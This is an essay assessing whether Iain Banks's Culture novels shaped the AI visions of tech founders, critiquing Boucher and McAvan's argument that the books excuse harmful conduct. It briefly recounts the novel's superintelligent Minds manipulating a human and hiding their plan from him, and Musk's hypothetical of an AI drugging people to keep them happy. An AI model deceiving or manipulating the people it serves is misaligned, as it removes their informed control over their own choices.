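The heads of the largest AI companies mention Banks more than any other novelist of the period. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects most of what they have said about him.

| Founder | Company | Connection with the Culture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | Called the series "brilliant" and "formative", and "the best picture of a post-AGI future" |
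| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Discussed *The Player of Games* in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX and xAI | Called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks"; his family office is called Excession |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | Called Banks "a huge personal favourite" when Amazon was planning a television series |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Facebook, now Meta | Chose *The Player of Games* for his book club in 2015 |
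| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Commentators often compare his plans with the Culture |

The evidence for the novels' influence is uneven. Boucher and McAvan's summary lists Altman among those who say they have read Banks, but in his case they cite only comparisons made by other people. Bezos had a series to promote, which makes his statements less reliable. Zuckerberg had been running Facebook for eleven years when he picked the novel, so his choice can't explain how he got into technology.

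Hassabis is the only one of the six whose words suggest that the books helped to shape him. He has also said that they show how the universe would look after humanity has built AI and lives alongside it. Strictly speaking, they don't show humanity's future, because the Culture's humans don't come from Earth, and Banks never told the story of how their ancestors built the first AIs. But the novels do depict life alongside AI, which may be what Hassabis values in them. In the quotations, he doesn't say what he expected from AI before he read Banks, so it's unclear whether the books changed his mind or depicted something he already hoped for.

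In *The Player of Games*, the champion Gurgeh enters a tournament in an empire that assigns rank, including the throne, by skill at a very complicated game. Amodei writes that the Culture's values, which he considers close to his own, are "a winning strategy", and he hopes that AI will speed movement towards democracy and the rule of law.

The plot gives Amodei's claim only weak support. Banks decided who would win, and within the story the Culture's superintelligent machines, called Minds, choose the player, manipulate him into going and keep the real plan from him. The emperor dies when a disguised drone reflects a shot back at him, and the empire falls apart. A country with admirable values and no Minds couldn't count on the same result. Amodei uses the novel as an illustration, so his claim can still be right. The essay came three years after he co-founded Anthropic, so it is better evidence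 of how he explains his hopes than of where they came from.

Many founders may mention the Culture partly because fiction offers few other attractive futures with superintelligent machines. Educating Silicon says the Culture is by far the most common answer when people ask what a good future with AI would look like. The blogger also noticed that the list contained far more dystopias than utopias, and guessed that utopias are boring to write about. If there are few attractive futures to choose from, people who want one will tend to name Banks's, even if they wanted such a future long before they read him.

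### Whether Banks gives the founders an excuse

The literary scholars Boucher and McAvan focus more on what the Culture offers the founders than on where the founders got their ideas. They ask why billionaires who favour minimal government love the books of Banks, a socialist who disliked the very rich.

Boucher and McAvan argue that the founders expect AI to arrive in two stages. The first will bring upheaval, with some projections putting white-collar unemployment at 30 to 40 per cent within a decade. The second will bring superintelligence and plenty for everyone. The founders need the second stage to justify the first, and Banks's Culture gives them an appealing, ready-made picture of it. Boucher and McAvan think the excuse comes from Special Circumstances, the branch of the Culture whose agents lie and kill in secret for a good cause. A reader who misses Banks's irony may conclude that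 remarkable people with good intentions are allowed to do the same. Boucher and McAvan add that science fiction doesn't strictly determine what the founders do.

Boucher and McAvan connect this with longtermism. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold as many as 10⁵⁸ digital lives. If every life counts the same, the roughly 10¹⁰ people who will be alive in the middle of this century make up one part in 10⁴⁸ of the total. On that reckoning, raising the chance of the large future by more than one in 10⁴⁸ would be worth the lives of everybody now on Earth, and Boucher and McAvan call the implications genocidal.

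This is a serious objection to anyone who reasons that way and accepts no other moral limits, but the reasoning doesn't come from Banks. The Culture has about thirty trillion (3 × 10¹³) people and a custom of one child per person. It could fill the galaxy with digital minds but chooses not to, which someone who wanted 10⁵⁸ lives would consider a terrible waste.

The argument about Special Circumstances also lacks direct evidence. Boucher and McAvan quote founders praising the Culture, its ships and its values, but none citing Special Circumstances to defend a company's actions. They infer the connection from the novels, the founders' conduct and a wider ideology. Some of their harshest material comes from the political blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wrote of unskilled workers whom society is "politically unwilling to kill and sell as organ meat". Boucher and McAvan say that reading Banks without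 irony would make most people equally disposable, but they offer no evidence that Yarvin got the idea from Banks, or that Hassabis or Amodei shares it. A company might also rush to build AI because its competitors are rushing, in which case its founder's favourite novel would make little difference. Boucher and McAvan's own emphasis on economic causes supports this explanation.

They are more persuasive about the risk of a comforting picture. In the Culture, nobody has to ask whether the Minds will turn out well, because they did so thousands of years ago. An executive who describes the future by pointing to Banks can skip the questions of how to get there and who will lose their livelihood or their vote on the way. The executive can do this even if the novel never changed their mind and is only convenient to mention in an interview.

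Musk is an example of an admirer whose tributes reveal little about his beliefs. Boucher and McAvan suggest, based largely on the name of his family office, that he sees himself as the Excession, the mysterious sphere that is beyond even the Minds. But Vice's *Why Are Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg Reading Utopian Sci-Fi?* points out that the Culture looks a lot like the future Musk was warning about. He had given millions of dollars to make AI safer, and had said that a superintelligence might decide to capture people and inject them with chemicals to keep them happy, and that "we'll be like a pet labrador if we're lucky". By then, SpaceX had named two of its drone ships *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*, after two of Banks's Minds.
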